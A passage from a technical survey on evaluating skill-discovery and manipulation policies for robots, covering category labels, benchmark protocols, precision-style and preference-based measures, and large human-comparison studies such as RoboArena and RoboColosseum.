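People can also sort behaviours into categories. In a 2026 method by Hussonnois and colleagues, a labeller sees a short segment of behaviour and either marks it as irrelevant or chooses a category, such as "running" or "kicking the ball". The method is based on findings in psychology that people readily group what they see into everyday categories without training.

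A network learns to predict the labels, and the program assigns each skill to one of the relevant categories. The more confidently the network places the skill's behaviour in that category, the more reward the skill earns. This resembles the discriminator reward of Eysenbach and colleagues, except that a person has decided what part of the skill's code means. Separate rewards for diversity and exploration encourage variety within each category.

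Labels make it possible to score a library with two standard measures:

precision = relevant skills / all skills

recall = named categories covered / all named categories

Suppose a football robot's ten skills are eight ways of running and two ways of lying down. If the named categories are running, kicking, passing and tackling, precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.25. Precision alone would make this library look good.

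Hussonnois and colleagues tested their method on a point that moves around a circular room divided into 2 to 16 sectors, with each sector as a category. They compared labels with preference comparisons, using an extended version of their 2025 method for the comparisons. Both methods received 1,400 pieces of feedback, and the researchers sampled 1,000 skills from each. They plot precision and recall without listing exact values. Comparisons did worse when there were many categories, and from four categories onwards the resulting skills covered the sectors much less well. Labels gave fairly even coverage throughout.

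The researchers explain this with a short calculation. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen segment is irrelevant, and let n be the number of relevant categories, all equally common. A label tells the program something about a relevant category whenever the segment is relevant, which has probability 1 − p. A comparison helps with a particular category only if one segment belongs to it and the other does not. The probability of that is

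q(1 − q), where q = (1 − p) / n

If half of all segments are irrelevant, a label is informative 50% of the time, however many categories there are. A comparison is informative 19% of the time with two categories, 11% with four and 3% with sixteen. With sixteen categories, 1,400 questions would yield 700 informative labels but only about 42 informative comparisons, fewer than three per category. The formula counts only one order of the two segments. Counting both would double the figures for comparisons, but they would still be roughly inversely proportional to the number of categories.

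The argument is sound for identifying which category a behaviour belongs to. But the calculation counts a comparison between two segments of running as uninformative because both belong to the same category, even though the comparison can show which one people prefer. The label "running" doesn't show this, since a stumbling run and a smooth one both get it.

Labelling effort can also be wasted when relevant behaviour is rare. With random sampling, only 15% of the labels for a four-legged robot and 2% of those for a one-legged hopper fell in a relevant category. Hussonnois and colleagues therefore use the network's predictions to choose what the labeller sees, which raised the share of relevant labels above 50% for every robot.

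In the main experiments, a program also generated these labels from hand-written rewards. For a smaller test with four sectors, the researchers gave 400 labels themselves in about 20 minutes. The resulting skills looked much like those from simulated labels, although the two sets of labels disagreed 30% of the time. However, the sectors were areas of a room, so the test is closer to state coverage than to distinguishing a run from a kick.

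A more serious objection is that categories fixed in advance exclude valuable behaviours that nobody named. Suppose the football robot learns to shield the ball with its body, but the list contains only running, kicking, passing and tackling. A labeller who keeps to the list marks the shielding as irrelevant, and training then favours other behaviour. The library's precision falls and its recall stays the same, so it scores worse even though the new skill is useful.

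The labelling screen has an "Add Semantic" button, which lets a labeller create a category after seeing something new, up to a preset number of categories. But the program discards whatever the network predicts to be irrelevant before it picks segments to show, so once the network has learned to treat shielding as irrelevant, the labeller may never see it again.

Hussonnois and colleagues acknowledge that the number of categories is fixed, and leave changing categories to future work. They also accept that their method learns only skills that are meaningful to people, which they consider desirable when the aim is aligned behaviour. That is a reasonable argument for excluding behaviour that people have watched and rejected, but not behaviour they haven't seen.

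The same objection applies to measuring skills against recordings of human movement. Rho, Trinh and colleagues trained their humanoid with 20 recorded motions and scored its behaviour partly by how closely its statistics matched those of the recordings. The robot learned to sidestep in many directions from a single recorded sidestep to the right. But a useful movement unlike any of the recordings would score poorly on that measure.

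Similarity judgements and free captions handle unexpected behaviours better than fixed categories do. A person can see that shielding is unlike both running and kicking without having a name for it, and a captioning model can describe it without a list of categories. A team that uses fixed categories could also catch unexpected behaviours by having people review a random sample of the segments that the network rejected.

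### The missing test against people

No published study appears to correlate algorithmic diversity scores with people's ratings of robot motion. Among the nearest results, *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 1.00 between a diversity score for sets of robot training data and the success of robots trained on them. This is good evidence that the score predicts task success, but nobody was asked whether the data looked varied.

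Research on predicting human movement has come closer to measuring diversity as people see it. *Deep Sequence Learning for Video Anticipation* (2020), a thesis, introduces automatic measures of the diversity and realism of predicted motions, and reports that they agree with human judgement and cost much less. But people have watched other people move all their lives, and may judge the motions of a four-legged robot or a jointed arm less consistently.

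A small test on robots would be enough. Researchers could show people clips from several libraries, ask each person to sort the clips into as many groups as they see, and compare the number of groups with each score. One useful comparison would be between a library of eight walks and a library of four walks and four rolls, both covering the same eight directions at the same speed. The two libraries would have the same x-y coverage and could have the same mutual information, so if people saw one group in the first and two in the second, neither score would show the difference.

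## Usefulness: what the skills can be made to do

Usefulness is how well an agent performs downstream tasks using its skills. The score comes from each task's own reward function, so a library of eight ways of walking may score higher than a more varied one if every task involves walking.

### The standard protocol

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, which teams still used in 2026. It has three simulated robots with four tasks each. A two-legged walker has to stand, walk, run and flip, a four-legged robot has to stand, walk, run and jump, and a robot arm has to reach four different positions. Each robot first trains for up to two million steps without a task reward, then for another 100,000 steps on one task with its reward. To make scores comparable between tasks, the researchers divide each score by that of an agent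 trained only on that task for two million steps.

The original benchmark reports only the score after the second round of training. Hussonnois and colleagues, in their work on category labels, took three scores for each task:

1. **Zero-shot:** they run a randomly chosen skill on the task without further training.
2. **Few-shot:** during the first 4,000 steps, they try out randomly chosen skills and keep the one that scores best. Its score at this point is the few-shot score.
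3. **Fine-tuning:** they train the chosen skill on the task reward for the remaining 96,000 steps and test it again.

The zero-shot score shows what a user would get without searching the library. The few-shot score shows roughly the best that the library contains, and the fine-tuning score shows how good a starting point the library is for further training.

Other teams use the 100,000 steps differently, so results on the same benchmark aren't always directly comparable. In their main comparison, Cho and colleagues drew skills at random instead of looking for the best one, and switched to a new skill every 50 steps while the network trained on the task. Their full method adds a controller that picks a skill at each step. Removing the controller lowered the total score by 6% for the four-legged robot and 4.5% for the arm, and made almost no difference for the walker.

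In 2021 the best methods reached only 40% to 70% of the benchmark's reference score. Methods that learn distinguishable skills, including DIAYN, did worse overall than methods that only explore. Skill learning has since caught up. A 2025 method by Cho and colleagues, which rewards both diversity and exploration, scored about 10% higher than APT, one of the two leading exploration methods of 2021 for robots given exact state information.

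Their experiments also give some evidence that diversity makes a library more useful. Without the diversity reward, the total score fell by 2% for the four-legged robot, 6% for the walker and 17% for the arm. Removing one of the two exploration rewards lowered the score by 21% for the walker and 16% for the four-legged robot, but made little difference for the arm. More skills did not always help, since a library of 16 did better than one of 32 on two of the three robots.

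### Probability of improvement

Training involves a lot of chance, and the same method can score well in one run and badly in the next. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, point out that most papers nevertheless rely on between three and ten runs per task. Among the remedies they suggest is a measure called the probability of improvement. It is the chance that a run of method X beats a run of method Y on a randomly chosen task:

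P(X > Y) = (1/M) Σ P(Xₘ > Yₘ)

M is the number of tasks, and Xₘ and Yₘ are the scores of the two methods on task m. To estimate the probability for one task, researchers compare every run of X with every run of Y and calculate the share that X wins, counting a tie as half a win. If X scores 510, 520 and 530 and Y scores 500, 505 and 515, X wins eight of the nine comparisons, so the estimate is 0.89. A value of 0.5 means neither method has an advantage.

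Agarwal and colleagues applied the measure to published claims and found that several reported improvements were only 50% to 70% likely. In one case, the method claimed to be better had a 40% to 50% chance of outperforming the other.

The probability of improvement does not account for the size of a win. Suppose method Y always scores 500 on ten tasks, while method X always scores 501 on nine of them but falls over and scores 0 on the tenth. The probability of improvement is 0.9 in favour of X, although X averages about 451 and Y averages 500. Someone choosing a method for a real robot would probably care more about the fall than about the nine narrow wins.

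Hussonnois and colleagues used this measure to compare their label-based method with five others. The score was above 0.5 against all five at every stage, but the zero-shot and few-shot results against their own earlier comparison-based method were too uncertain to rule out a tie.

However, the relevant categories were the benchmark's own tasks, and the simulated labels came from those tasks' reward functions. The methods without feedback didn't have this information. The result is good evidence that labels can steer skills towards known tasks, but it doesn't show how useful the library would be for a task chosen only after the skills were learned.

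### What choosing the best skill hides

A few-shot score depends on one skill, so it reveals little about the rest of the library. Suppose scores on a task run from 0 to 1,000. Library A has one skill that scores 900 and nineteen that throw the robot to the floor and score 0. Library B has twenty skills that each score 600. The table gives the average result when a team tries one, four or all twenty skills, without repeats, and keeps the best.

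| Library | One random skill | Best of 4 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one excellent, nineteen harmful | 45 | 180 | 900 |
| B: twenty decent | 600 | 600 | 600 |

If each trial lasts 200 steps, 4,000 steps are enough to try all twenty skills. Library A then beats B every time, so its probability of improvement over B is 1. If each trial lasts 1,000 steps, the team can try only four skills, and B wins on average. A has the higher average only if the team tries at least fourteen skills, so the ranking depends on trial length, a detail of the protocol unrelated to the skills.

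The score also doesn't measure the effort of the search. Nineteen falls do no harm in a simulator, but with a real robot the team would have to sit through all of them to find the one good skill.

The zero-shot score reveals the problem with library A here only because its harmful skills also fail at the task. Suppose the task is to cover ground, and the nineteen skills do it quickly while banging the robot's knees on the floor. If each scores 700, library A averages 710 and beats B on all three measures.

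Diversity can make the best skill easier to find. Cho and colleagues prove this for a selector that has some recordings of the desired behaviour and picks the skill whose visited states are most similar. They measure the difference between two behaviours on a scale from 0, for the same states visited equally often, to 1, for no states in common. Let δ be the difference between the two most similar skills in the library, and ε the difference between the desired behaviour and the closest skill. The number of recordings that guarantees a reliable choice is proportional to

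1 / (δ − 2ε)²

If δ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, the bracket is 0.7. If ε rises to 0.4, the bracket shrinks to 0.1 and the guarantee requires 49 times as many recordings. Once ε reaches half of δ, there is no guarantee. So diversity helps the selector only when the library contains something close to what the user wants.

### What fine-tuning erases

Fine-tuning changes the network itself, whereas a controller only chooses among frozen skills, so the fine-tuned behaviour may have little in common with the original skill. Fine-tuning can turn flailing into a decent run, but if the task reward depends only on speed, it can also turn a slow, steady gait into a fast and clumsy one, which the benchmark would record as an improvement.

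Hussonnois and colleagues deliberately made their simulated labeller give wrong answers. When more than half of the labels were wrong, zero-shot and few-shot scores fell sharply, yet every library improved after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may therefore hide some of the damage from bad labels, and a paper that reported only the final scores could understate it.

The skills may also contribute little to the final score. Laskin and colleagues found that robots with exact state information often did about as well when they started the 100,000 steps from a random network instead of a pretrained one. In half of the 18 comparisons they plotted, longer training without a reward either didn't help or made the later result worse. A fine-tuning score therefore needs a random network's score for comparison, and the zero-shot score is the better evidence about the skill library.

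Laskin and colleagues also warn that robots trained without a reward may behave in ways people didn't intend, and could harm themselves or their surroundings. Their benchmark doesn't measure this. One of its four walker tasks even rewards flipping, so a robot like the rolling cheetah that nobody wanted could score well on it.

### Success rates and what they leave out

Research on robot arms usually tests one task at a time, with policies that learned from human demonstrations. The standard measure is the success rate, the share of rollouts that end with the task done. Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025) argue in *RoboEval* that the success rate hides large differences in how robots do the task. They tested six policies on eight simulated tasks for a two-armed robot and recorded 13 other measures, including path length, smoothness, dropped objects and collisions.

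The table shows four of the policies on a two-block stacking task. A self-collision is a contact between two parts of the robot.

| Policy | Success rate | Self-collisions per episode | Collisions with surroundings per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 4% | 23.6 | 2.6 |
| Diffusion Policy | 6% | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| ACT | 18% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| π0.5 | 40% | 1.9 | 2.2 |

GR00T and Diffusion Policy have almost the same success rate, but the robot hit itself nearly twelve times as often under GR00T. Their episodes were about equally long, at 966 and 979 steps, so the difference isn't due to GR00T having more time to collide. Success rate is also a poor guide to self-collisions higher up the table, since π0.5 succeeded far more often than Diffusion Policy but had self-collisions about as often. Diffusion Policy had more collisions with the surroundings than GR00T, so it was not safer in every respect.

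Across all eight tasks, the policy with the highest success rate came first in only 34 of 104 comparisons on the other measures. Wang and colleagues conclude that success is a poor proxy for overall quality. This is mostly right, but the success rate is still informative. If it had no connection with the other measures, the most successful of six policies would come first about 17 times by chance, half as often as it did. Even so, a team that reports only the success rate will usually fail to identify the policy that is smoothest or collides least.

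The extra measures also help when nearly every attempt fails. On a tray-lifting task, three policies never succeeded but completed between a third and a half of the stages on average. But some measures are easy to misread. GR00T never let a block slip in the stacking task, which may only mean that it rarely held one.

Smoothness, which Wang and colleagues measure by jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), is another example. ACT moved with less jerk than the human demonstrators on every task, although it was slower and failed far more often. The researchers attribute the lower jerk to learned policies smoothing out the small, jerky corrections that the demonstrators made as they steered the robot remotely.

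### Grading precision

Someone still has to decide how much each of the 13 measures matters. *Shades of Success* (Genua, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) reduces one aspect of quality, how precisely a robot handles objects, to a single grade. Its method, SPECTRA, learns from 30 successful demonstrations of each task by a scripted robot in simulation.

SPECTRA first divides the task into stages, such as approaching, grasping and inserting. At each stage, it records where the objects and the gripper are relative to one another and looks for directions in which the demonstrations vary little. Demonstrations of inserting a peg, for example, have nearly the same sideways position and tilt as the peg enters the hole, but vary much more before the robot grasps it. SPECTRA treats a direction as important if the typical variation is below 4 millimetres, after converting rotations into the distance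 they move points on the object.

To grade a new rollout, it adds a cost whenever the robot strays in an important direction by more than the demonstrations normally did. The grade is

Q = γ × exp(−c/2)

Here c is the average cost over the rollout, and γ is 1 if the objects end up in the right place and 0 otherwise. A successful rollout with no cost gets a grade of 1, one with an average cost of 1 gets 0.61, and a failure gets 0.

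As a check, the researchers tilted objects while the robot carried them. A 45-degree tilt lowered the average grade for placing a can from 0.99 to 0.65. For a ball, whose orientation doesn't matter, the average fell only to 0.92.

The more important comparison is between the automatic measures and human ratings. Fifteen raters scored 105 rollouts from three learned policies from 1 to 5, without knowing which policy they were watching. The table shows how closely each automatic measure matched the raters' average ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The researchers compared path length and jerk only among successful rollouts, because neither measure reflects failure.

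| Measure | All 105 rollouts | 81 successful rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| SPECTRA grade | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Learned measure of task progress | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Vision-language model watching the video | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Shorter path | – | 0.42 |
| Lower jerk | – | 0.33 |

SPECTRA's 0.61 is more informative than its 0.81, because the 0.81 includes failures, which are easy for people and programs to mark down. The 0.61 is a good result for a method that used no human ratings. The raters also agreed less with one another about successful rollouts than about the whole set.

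SPECTRA did best on tasks that need the most precision, such as plugging in a charger (0.87 among successes). It did poorly on closing a drawer, where its grade reached only 0.22 while low jerk reached 0.54, because people judged that task mainly by how smoothly the robot moved. But for inserting a peg, raters tended to prefer rollouts with longer paths and more jerk if the peg was well aligned.

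Genua and colleagues also tested whether the grades help with training. For each of two tasks, they collected 180 human demonstrations and trained one policy on the 100 with the highest grades and another on 100 chosen at random. On a real robot arm, the policies trained on the highest-graded demonstrations succeeded in nine of ten attempts on each task, while those trained on random demonstrations succeeded in five on one task and six on the other. This is encouraging, but each policy was trained only once, and ten attempts are too few to say how large the benefit is.

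Like the scores based on recorded human movement, SPECTRA's grade would penalize a robot that finds a better way to do the task, as the researchers acknowledge. SPECTRA also tracks only the objects and the gripper, so GR00T's grade would not change if its arms knocked together 23 times without disturbing a block.

### Who sets the tasks

All these scores depend on tasks usually chosen by a small group of researchers, who also decide what counts as success. *RoboPlayground* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets other people write the tasks. A user describes a task with blocks in ordinary language, and a language model turns the description into a simulation with objects, starting positions and a test for success. The system then checks that the goal is physically possible. In a study with 26 participants, most of them students, 69% preferred it to the two alternatives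 they tried.

The researchers then asked people to write up to 50 tasks each and measured variety by the average language distance between the descriptions. With ten tasks from each person, variety kept rising as they added more people, but when they added more tasks from a single person, it rose quickly and then levelled off. The combined set was also more varied than any one person's tasks.

As with caption scores, some of this difference may come from wording, since two people can describe the same tower in different ways. The researchers looked at groups of similar tasks and reported that the combined set had spatial relations and success conditions that single authors had missed. Having other people sort the tasks by what the robot has to do would be a stronger check.

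A benchmark with too few tasks can make a policy look much more capable than it is. In the same paper, one policy placed two blocks on a coloured patch in 96% of attempts and stacked a red block on a yellow one in 66%. But when the task was to stack two blocks on a patch, none of the six policies succeeded in more than 2% of attempts.

However, the system generated these harder tasks automatically from the training tasks, so they don't show that tasks written by more people would have exposed the same weakness. Wang and colleagues also did not test whether tasks from more people would change which policy ranks first. If they would, the rankings from a benchmark such as Laskin's, with twelve tasks chosen by one team, partly reflect what that team thought a robot should be able to do.

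## Desirability: what people prefer

Researchers usually test desirability with preference comparisons, asking a person which of two recorded segments of behaviour is better. The method suits judgements that are easy to make but hard to write down. Almost anyone would object to the robot that carries a glass of water on its back, but a reward function that correctly scored every way of carrying a glass would be very long.

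### From comparisons to scores

A robot in training needs a score at every step, and comparisons don't supply one directly. Researchers therefore train a reward model, a neural network that scores each step so that the totals agree with people's answers. The usual link between scores and answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of two segments, the probability that a person prefers the first is

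P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

Equal totals give each segment a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring segment a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Under this model, people sometimes contradict themselves, mostly when two segments are close in quality. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded answers as likely as possible. If the network gives the first segment a 73% chance, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, when the person picks it and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, when they pick the other one.

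The second form of the formula contains only the difference between the scores, which is the model's main limit. Suppose a robot delivers a glass smoothly in one segment, with a score of 2, and a little unsteadily in another, with a score of 1. The chance of preferring the first is 73%. The chance is the same if the robot throws the glass at someone's feet in the first segment, with a score of −8, and at their head in the second, with a score of −9. Adding the same number to every segment's score changes none of the predicted answers, so a score of zero has no particular meaning, and comparisons can't show whether either behaviour is acceptable.

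Comparing an unsteady delivery with a throw would at least show a large difference between them. But if every recorded behaviour is bad, the least bad one still ranks first.

The missing zero often does no harm during training. When all runs last equally long, adding a constant to every step's reward changes every total by the same amount, so the robot learns the same behaviour. But if a run can end early, a positive constant rewards the robot for prolonging it, and a negative one rewards it for ending the run quickly, perhaps by falling over. The zero also matters when deciding whether to use the robot.

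### Preferred places

One early way to use comparisons in skill discovery was to learn which places people like. *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2023) describes a method, CDP, that does this while the robot is still learning. An earlier method, SkiP, used preferences to extract skills from existing recordings.

CDP works in a cycle. It fits a reward model to people's comparisons, rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, and marks every state above a chosen threshold as part of the preferred region. It then looks for distinct skills within that region and sends the robot out to collect more experience, with the exploration reward

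r(s) − log ρ(s)

Here r(s) is the learned preference score of state s, and ρ(s) measures how often the robot already visits it. The reward is highest in states that people seem to like and the robot rarely visits. People then compare segments of the new experience, and the cycle repeats.

The missing zero is a problem here too. If rescaling always gives the best state a score of 1, some region counts as preferred even when people dislike everything they have seen.

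A more basic problem is that a robot can reach a good place in a bad way. The robot with the glass on its back, for example, ends up beside the right chair. In a later test in a simulated room, Hussonnois and colleagues found that CDP learned to reach a variety of safe places but took undesirable routes to some of them.

### Preferred behaviour along the whole route

Their 2025 method, Human-aligned Skill Discovery or HaSD, was a response to this problem. It adds a preference score to the reward at every step:

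r = α × r_preference + r_distance

The second term is LSD's distance reward. The weight α sets how much preference counts relative to diversity. In most experiments α is 0.2, so a distance reward of 1 cancels a preference score of −5. The robot can therefore take a step that people strongly dislike if the distance reward is large enough. For the first part of training α is 0, because an untrained robot produces little behavior worth comparing.

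Choosing α in advance is difficult, and trying several values would normally require collecting new feedback for each. A variant, α-HaSD, gives the policy α as an extra input. During training, α is drawn at random from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and the user can set α afterwards. The policy also handled values between these, such as 0.4, but not values outside the range.

Hussonnois and colleagues first tested both versions on a point that moves around a circular room with four hazardous areas. The preferred paths went as far as possible from the centre while avoiding the hazards, and the comparisons came from a written reward function instead of a person. The researchers plotted each skill library by its coverage of the room and its alignment, which is the average preference score of its skills. A library is on the Pareto front if no other library is at least as good on both measures and better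 on one.

LSD covered the room well but had low alignment. HaSD kept most of the coverage and raised alignment considerably. The researchers also tested two versions of SMERL, which pursues a high reward first and then looks for variety among the behaviours that achieve it. One version received the true reward and the other learned it from comparisons. Both had slightly better alignment than HaSD but much lower coverage. None of the three approaches beats the others on both measures, so the plot alone doesn't show which is best. The plot also hides differences within a library, since nine skills that score 1 and one that scores 0 have the same average as ten that score 0.9.

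The researchers compared sets of libraries using a single number, hypervolume. On a plot with two axes, this is the area covered by rectangles drawn from the origin to each dot, counting overlaps once. Suppose one setting of α gives an alignment of 0.6 and a coverage of 0.7, and another gives 0.9 and 0.3. Together they cover an area of 0.51. Adding a third setting with an alignment of 0.2 and a coverage of 0.9 raises the area to 0.55. A method can therefore score higher by offering a wider choice, even if most users would reject some of the settings.

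The amount of feedback mattered a lot. The standard settings for this room allow 1,280 comparisons, in ten sessions. With only 40, HaSD was no better aligned than LSD, which uses no feedback. Reducing the feedback hurt SMERL with preferences more, probably because it depends on the learned reward before it introduces any variety.

Results on more complicated robots are harder to interpret. In a square room with hazards, LSD barely learned to move a simulated car, a four-legged robot or an ant, so HaSD had to rely mainly on its preference reward. That reward favoured travelling far, so the feedback also drove exploration. In another room, HaSD moved a box to more places than LSD did with each of the five robots tested. But the preference in that test was to move the box as far as possible, and LSD was given no information that the box mattered.

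### The navigation test

Hussonnois and colleagues also tested the skills by training a controller that chose a skill at every step to move the point between random positions in the circular room. The controller received a reward only for reaching the goal and had no information about where the hazards were, so any avoidance of hazards had to come from the skills. The table shows averages over nine training runs, each tested on 1,000 goals. The cost rises when the point enters a hazard.

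| Method | Goals reached | Cost | Rank on goals | Rank on cost | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| LSD | 99.5% | 12.0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| SMERL with preferences | 68.9% | 3.9 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| SMERL with the true reward | 75.6% | 9.5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

HaSD comes first in neither column, but it wins by one point when the researchers add the two ranks. SMERL with preferences would tie with it if the cost rank counted twice, and LSD would if the goals rank counted twice. Removing SMERL with the true reward, which isn't close to winning, would leave all three tied at 4, because LSD would move up to third on cost and SMERL with preferences to third on goals.

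HaSD looks better when judged by percentages and costs than by ranks. Its success rate was one percentage point lower than LSD's and its cost was 44% lower, a trade-off most users would accept. The choice between HaSD and SMERL with preferences is less obvious, because HaSD reached far more goals but its cost was about 70% higher. Someone whose robot moves empty boxes would probably choose HaSD, while someone whose robot works beside a stairwell might find both costs too high.

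### Labels that fix a level

Labelling segments one at a time shows whether a person considers each one good or bad, which a comparison can't show because the preferred segment may still be bad. In COLLIE (Luan and colleagues, 2026), a labeller sees a single 20-step segment and marks it good, neutral or bad. Luan and colleagues avoid comparisons partly because people often can't tell two segments apart. They expect this problem to be worse when feedback is scarce and the future task is unknown.

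COLLIE doesn't train a reward model. It uses METRA's learned map, on which successive states are at most 1 unit apart. For any state, the program finds the distance on this map to the nearest good, neutral and bad labels, d₂, d₁ and d₀. It then calculates a weight w between 0 and 2:

w = (2e^(−d₂) + e^(−d₁)) / (e^(−d₂) + e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₀))

The robot's reward is METRA's distance reward multiplied by w. Deep inside a bad region, w is close to 0, so the robot earns almost nothing for travelling there, and deep inside a good region, the reward nearly doubles.

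This assumes that neighbouring states are about equally desirable, which is reasonable on open floor but not at the edge of a hole. Suppose a state with a bad label lies 1 unit from a state with a good one, and the nearest neutral label is far away. The good state then has a weight of 1.46 and the bad one 0.54, so the first step over the edge still earns about a quarter of the maximum. The weight also never falls below zero, so a robot that crosses a bad region can lose time and reward but is not penalised for being there.

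The labeller normally gives 40 labels, or 100 for robots that learn from camera images. COLLIE selects segments unlike those it has already shown to the labeller. In a test where an ant had to avoid four holes, this gave a safe state coverage of 1,149, compared with 634 when segments were chosen at random. Safe state coverage is the number of acceptable floor squares covered minus the number of unacceptable ones. The next table shows it for three ant tasks, averaged over five training runs. DoDont* is a version of DoDont that Luan and colleagues adapted to learn from feedback collected during training.

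| What counts as acceptable | METRA, no labels | DoDont* | COLLIE | Hand-written guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in the northern quarter | −1,426 | 1,307 | 1,333 | 1,381 |
| Staying inside a circle | −1,247 | −428 | 362 | 621 |
| Staying out of four holes | 1,179 | 1,132 | 1,149 | 1,296 |

COLLIE's largest gain over DoDont* is in the circle task, where it also falls furthest short of hand-written guidance. In the task with holes, METRA scored slightly higher than COLLIE without using any labels, but it entered far more unacceptable squares. About 91% of the squares COLLIE visited were acceptable, compared with 75% for METRA, which works out to roughly 130 unacceptable squares for COLLIE and 600 for METRA. METRA still scored higher because the score subtracts unacceptable squares from acceptable ones, and METRA visited more squares overall.

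With fewer labels, the results were worse and less predictable. In the northern task, the average fell from 1,333 with 40 labels to 1,036 with 20 and 801 with 10, and with 10 labels the standard deviation between runs was 654. In the circle task, when people gave the 40 labels per run instead of the usual program, the average was 361, almost the same as the program's 362. These labellers had read the task description, so this is good evidence that people can apply a simple rule to drawings of a path, but it doesn't show what they would have preferred if they hadn't been given a rule.

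Luan and colleagues also ran the ant's skills on a movement task with a penalty of 20 for every step in an unacceptable area. They write that COLLIE had the highest average and the best single skill in every variant, but their table shows that in the circle task COLLIE's skills averaged −913, while DIAYN's, which hardly moved the ant from its starting point, averaged 210. COLLIE's best skill scored 674 and DIAYN's 245, so a user who could identify COLLIE's best skill would still prefer its library.

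The experiments do not compare COLLIE with HaSD or CDP, so they don't show whether labels work better than comparisons for the same amount of human effort. With only three labels, a labeller can't rank two good runs. The labels also mark an absolute level of quality only if the labeller's standard stays the same. For example, someone who has watched an ant fall over for half an hour may start to label a stagger as good.

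### Preference as a final exam

People can also compare policies after training. The largest such comparisons test policies that control real robot arms from camera images and written instructions.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses a network of evaluators at seven universities, all with the same type of robot arm. An evaluator arranges a scene, writes a task and runs two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which policies they are. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which one was better and explains why. The study covered seven policies and 612 comparisons.

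To check this ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, bringing the total to 4,284 rollouts. The researchers averaged the progress scores from all the rollouts to get a reference ranking. The preference ranking matched it better than the ranking from a conventional test, in which each policy makes 44 attempts across 17 fixed tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match.

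This is strong evidence that comparisons by many people on varied tasks can identify the more capable policies. However, the conventional test was at a disadvantage, because the reference ranking came from the same tasks as the preferences. Since progress scores define the reference, close agreement with it can only show that preferences measure progress well.

Cases where preferences and progress scores disagree are better evidence for that. In 11% of comparisons (about 67), the evaluator either preferred the policy with the lower score or preferred one policy even though the scores were equal. In one case, both policies closed a drawer most of the way, but one went straight to it while the other wandered off towards some plastic food. In another, both put a cup on the table, but then one returned to its starting pose while the other kept grabbing the cup.

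Oddly, the formula that Atreya and colleagues use for their best ranking does not account for such judgements. It adds the difficulty of each task to the Bradley-Terry model and treats a preference for policy A over policy B as meaning that A solved the task and B did not. A preference for the calmer of two successful policies still counts as a win, but the formula treats it as a difference in ability.

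*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang et al., 2026) reports a much larger study from September and October 2026. Evaluators made 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories. They tested five specialised robot policies and three general-purpose AI models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7). The evaluators recorded which system they preferred in each comparison, but the main ranking uses success, and the comparison by task type uses progress.

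The results show the 73% problem in practice. The researchers estimated how often each system would make more progress than an average competitor, counting a tie as half a win. MolmoAct2, the strongest specialised policy, scored between 58% and 77% across six types of task. But it completed only 6% to 13% of its tasks, and no system completed more than 13% of any type. Someone who saw only the comparative scores could easily think MolmoAct2 was reliable.

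The study's main ranking avoids this by modelling success itself. The probability that a system completes a task is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

where θ is the system's ability and β is the difficulty of the task. This looks like the Bradley-Terry formula, but the comparison is with the task and not with another robot. A task that both systems complete therefore counts as easier than one that both fail, whereas a plain comparison would record a tie in each case.

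Some rankings were unstable even with thousands of trials. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites into two halves and ranked the systems separately in each. For two of the robots, the two rankings matched on about 85% of pairs of systems. For the third, a low-cost arm called the SO-101, they matched on only 59%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Expert grades are an alternative to comparisons. Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) collected more than 13,000 recordings of real robot arms, including 2,800 failures, for *Eval-Actions*. For a subset of these, ten experts each gave a grade from 1 to 10 based on success, smoothness, visible collisions and efficiency. Grades of 1 to 3 mean low quality, 4 to 7 acceptable and 8 to 10 high quality, so a grade, unlike a preference, shows whether a behaviour is good enough.

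The experts' rankings of the recordings agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.91 between each expert's ranking and that of the others. But the experts knew whether each attempt had succeeded, and success was one of the criteria, so some of the agreement comes from everyone marking down the same failures. Genua and colleagues saw a similar effect with SPECTRA, whose match with human judgements fell from 0.81 to 0.61 when they left out the failures. A correlation for successful attempts alone would be more informative for the experts' rankings too.

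Liu and colleagues also trained a model, AutoEval, to predict the experts' average grade from video and a summary of the robot's motion. Its predictions correlated with the grades at 0.81, and it correctly identified success or failure 90.6% of the time. The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.84, for a second set of labels. The researchers produced these with a weighted formula of success, smoothness, collisions and time, chosen to reproduce experts' rankings of small batches of recordings. The higher figure may only mean that a formula is easier to predict than a person. AutoEval is accurate enough to sort thousands of recordings, but it misjudges success in nearly one case in ten, so people still need to decide between policies that perform similarly.

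### The case for asking people

The main argument for preferences is that they capture qualities nobody has managed to write as a rule. The experiments with HaSD and COLLIE don't really test this, because nearly all of them used written rules to simulate preferences, such as travelling far or staying out of holes. Even HaSD's preference for L-shaped paths came from a formula about angles.

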